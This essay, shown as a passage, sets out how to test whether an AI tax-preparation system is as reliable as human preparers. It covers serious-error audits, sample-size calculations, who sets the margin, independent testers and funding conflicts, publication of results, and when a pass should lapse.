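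A separate audit counts serious errors, because a good average grade can hide them. The registration defines a serious error as one that would make the client pay at least $500 too much or too little, expose her to a penalty, or lose her an allowance that she can't claim later. Overpayments have to count, because otherwise an overly cautious system could avoid penalties by claiming nothing. An auditor interviews the client again from a fixed questionnaire and prepares a new return. This can uncover income that the first preparer never asked about, which checking only the return would miss. No one files a return until the auditor has corrected it, so the system's mistakes don't harm clients during the test.

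The tester then reruns 300 of the cases with the clients' answers slightly reworded and counts how often the system's figure for the tax due changes by $500 or more. A registered limit on these changes guards against a system that got the first version right by luck.

Each client also answers five factual questions about her own return, such as how much she owes, when she must pay, and what change in her circumstances she would have to report. Bean and colleagues found that much of the information chatbots could provide never reached their users' final answers, and asking clients whether they were satisfied wouldn't reveal that loss. The AI's clients have to answer the factual questions about as well as the human preparers' clients do.

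The registration specifies how to resolve disagreements between auditors. If the first auditor finds a serious error, a second checks the file without seeing the first one's verdict, and if the two disagree, a third decides. The second auditor also checks a random sample of the returns that the first one cleared, to estimate how many errors a single auditor misses. Where the law allows two treatments, either is acceptable if the preparer explained the choice to the client. Under a similar rule, MYCIN's penicillin prescription, on which the judges disagreed, might have counted as acceptable.

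The tester calculates the final result twice, once counting every disputed case as an error and once counting none. If the two results lead to different verdicts, the system has not passed. This prevents a tie-breaking vote on a few ambiguous returns from deciding whether the system passes.

### How many returns the test needs

The AI passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its serious error rate and the preparers' stays below the non-inferiority margin. The number of returns needed in each arm, meaning on each side of the comparison, is approximately

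*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the rate of serious errors that the tester expects from both the system and the preparers, and *d* is the non-inferiority margin. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both measured error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and gives a system that is worse than the preparers by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a system that equals the preparers an 80% chance of passing.

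If both sides make serious errors in 2% of returns and the margin is one percentage point, then

*n* = 7.84 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 3,070

With about 3,070 returns on each side, the preparers will probably make around 61 serious errors. If they make exactly 61, the AI can make up to 69 and still pass.

The margin has a very large effect on the size of the test, because halving it quadruples the number of returns:

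| Margin | Returns per arm | Extra serious errors the margin allows per 100,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | About 770 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | About 3,070 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | About 12,300 | 500 |

Every test needs a margin greater than zero, even under a strict definition of expert-level reliability, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

The formula assumes that every return is independent evidence, and returns by the same preparer are not. A preparer who misunderstands a rule will misapply it for every client it affects, so fifty returns from her reveal less about the profession than one return each from fifty preparers. To allow for this, the tester multiplies the number of human-prepared returns by

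1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of returns per preparer and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster. It is 0 if one error by a preparer makes another no more likely, and 1 if each preparer gets either everything wrong or everything right. Suppose *ρ* is 0.02. With 50 returns per preparer, the multiplier is 1.98 and the human arm needs about 6,080 returns. With ten per preparer it needs only about 3,630, but the tester has to recruit 363 preparers instead of 122.

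The AI's repeated mistakes don't require the same correction, because the claim is about this one system, and the errors it makes by always misapplying a rule are part of its true error rate. Clients of one practice may also resemble each other, for example because the office is near a hospital and many of them are nurses. Assigning clients at random within each practice removes most of that problem.

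The expected error rate may be wrong too. If preparers and the AI both make serious errors in 4% of returns, the test needs about 6,020 returns per arm for a one-point margin. The registration can let the tester check the combined error rate halfway through, without learning which side made the errors, and enlarge the sample if necessary. This avoids a test too small to pass a good system, and because the tester can't see which side is ahead, they can't stop when the score looks favourable.

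Requiring a system to pass on several measures also makes the test harder. If a system as good as the preparers had an 80% chance of passing on each of three measures (serious errors, grades and client understanding), and the results were independent, it would pass all three only 51% of the time. Grades and understanding can be measured precisely with smaller samples than serious errors. If graders would sign 80% of returns from both the system and the preparers, and the margin for grades is five percentage points, grading 1,000 returns from each gives the system an 80% chance of passing on grades, and grading 2,000 from each gives it about a 98% chance.

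The audit is the most expensive part of the test. At two hours a return, auditing 3,070 returns from the AI and 3,630 from the preparers would take about 13,400 hours, or $1.34 million at $100 an hour. It would be absurd to spend that much on testing a single accountant, but for a system with half a million clients it comes to less than $3 per client.

### Who should set the margin

A one-point margin is loose when the error rate is 2%, because it allows 50% more serious errors than the preparers make. A two-point margin allows twice as many as they make. The Swedish breast-screening trial set its margin at 20% of the ordinary rate. The equivalent here would be 0.4 points, which would require about 19,200 returns per arm.

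Whether a margin is acceptable depends on what clients get in exchange. If using the system saves a client $200 but adds a one-in-100 risk of a serious error, she comes out ahead on average as long as such an error costs her less than $20,000. But a few clients will lose heavily even if the average client gains, and an underpaid tax bill also harms other taxpayers. Tax experts can estimate the cost of an error, but they have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking to save money.

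The company has reason to want a wide margin and the preparers' professional association a narrow one, so a regulator should set the margin. It should hear from both, as well as from clients and the tax authority, and publish its reasons before the test starts. Otherwise someone could widen the margin just enough to let a favoured system pass.

### Who should run the test and pay for it

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

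Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, until a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify the claim. The panel was an improvement, but experts also need a rule for what counts as passing, and Scientific American asked how this group would decide. In April 2026 the two companies changed their terms again and made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress, which Willison concludes ended the AGI clause.

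A developer's funding of a benchmark can create a conflict of interest even when it doesn't decide the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and agreed with the benchmark's maker to keep the funding secret until the release of its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI kept the promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

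METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different weakness. OpenAI gave METR confidential information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential material and didn't change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

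ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs but has stronger protections. In its policy, it promises to disclose donors, bars sponsors from delaying results, and sets a 30-day limit for publication. Staff with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it. An academic panel reviews the methods, though not every result.

The tax test could go further by having the company pay the regulator a fixed fee before the test and letting the regulator appoint the tester, who would then have no reason to please the company in the hope of more work. The tester would hold the cases. The company could ask for trade secrets and clients' personal details to be removed, but couldn't stop the verdict. The tax authority shouldn't run the test alone, because it may worry less about clients who pay too much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators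 could also check whether a test's design can support the claim. A statistician doing this would reject a plan to prove a one-point margin with only 200 returns.

### What the tester should publish

Researchers often leave out details that readers need to interpret expert grades. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 such details and counted any mention, however inadequate. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

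| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Payment of judges | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | None |

The papers that gave a sample size had a median of 170 items. Under the formula above, a tax test with 170 returns in each arm could only support a margin of about four points. That margin would let through a system that made three times as many serious errors as the preparers. A sample of 170 may be enough to compare writing quality, but it is too small to test for errors this rare.

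Mei and colleagues describe their own study to show what concise reporting looks like. The description's figures for agreement between the people who coded the papers differ from those in the methods section. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the findings, but it is a good reason to publish the individual judgements as well as a summary, so that others can catch such errors.

For the tax test, the tester should publish the registration, any departures from it, and the result of every attempt, so that nobody can report only the successes. Readers also need to know who paid for the test, who graded it and how well the graders agreed. An anonymised description of each serious error, whether by the AI or the experts, would let readers judge whether the definition of a serious error was sensible and whether some errors were far worse than others. The tester should keep unused cases private, because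 a developer could train the next version on them.

Companies should disclose corrections to their published test results. TNW reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while settings and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. This would let readers tell an honest correction from a search for a better number.

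### When a pass lapses

A pass applies to the system that took the test, including its harness, instructions and tools. Vaccaro warns that companies can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the registration should identify the exact version and the company should have to report every change. The pass should lapse if the company replaces the underlying model, if a new tax law changes rules that the system applies, or if the company starts accepting clients outside the original limits.

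Repeating the whole test after every small update would be impractical. The tester could instead run the updated system on stored cases and audit only the returns that differ from the earlier version's. If 120 of 3,070 returns change, two auditors could finish in about three weeks. However, stored interviews don't include a client's answers to new questions, and the company may gradually tune its system to cases it has already seen. ARC Prize limits a similar problem by releasing a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. A yearly test on new clients would limit this tuning for tax returns, and would be needed anyway if the law changed every year.

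Each new version should be compared with the human preparers, not with the version that passed before it. If each version only has to come within one percentage point of the previous one, the error rate could rise from 2% to 7% over five updates without any comparison exceeding the margin.

Regular audits between tests would catch a sudden decline. Suppose the regulator audits 300 random returns each quarter and suspends the pass if 12 or more contain serious errors. A system that still errs in 2% of returns has about a 2% chance of a false alarm each quarter. If its error rate jumps to 5%, the audit has about an 80% chance of triggering a suspension in the first quarter. Smaller declines would take longer to detect, though the regulator could combine results from several quarters to find them.

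The human baseline can also go out of date. If better software helps preparers cut their serious errors from 2% of returns to 1%, a system that still makes such errors in 2% of returns no longer matches the preparers.
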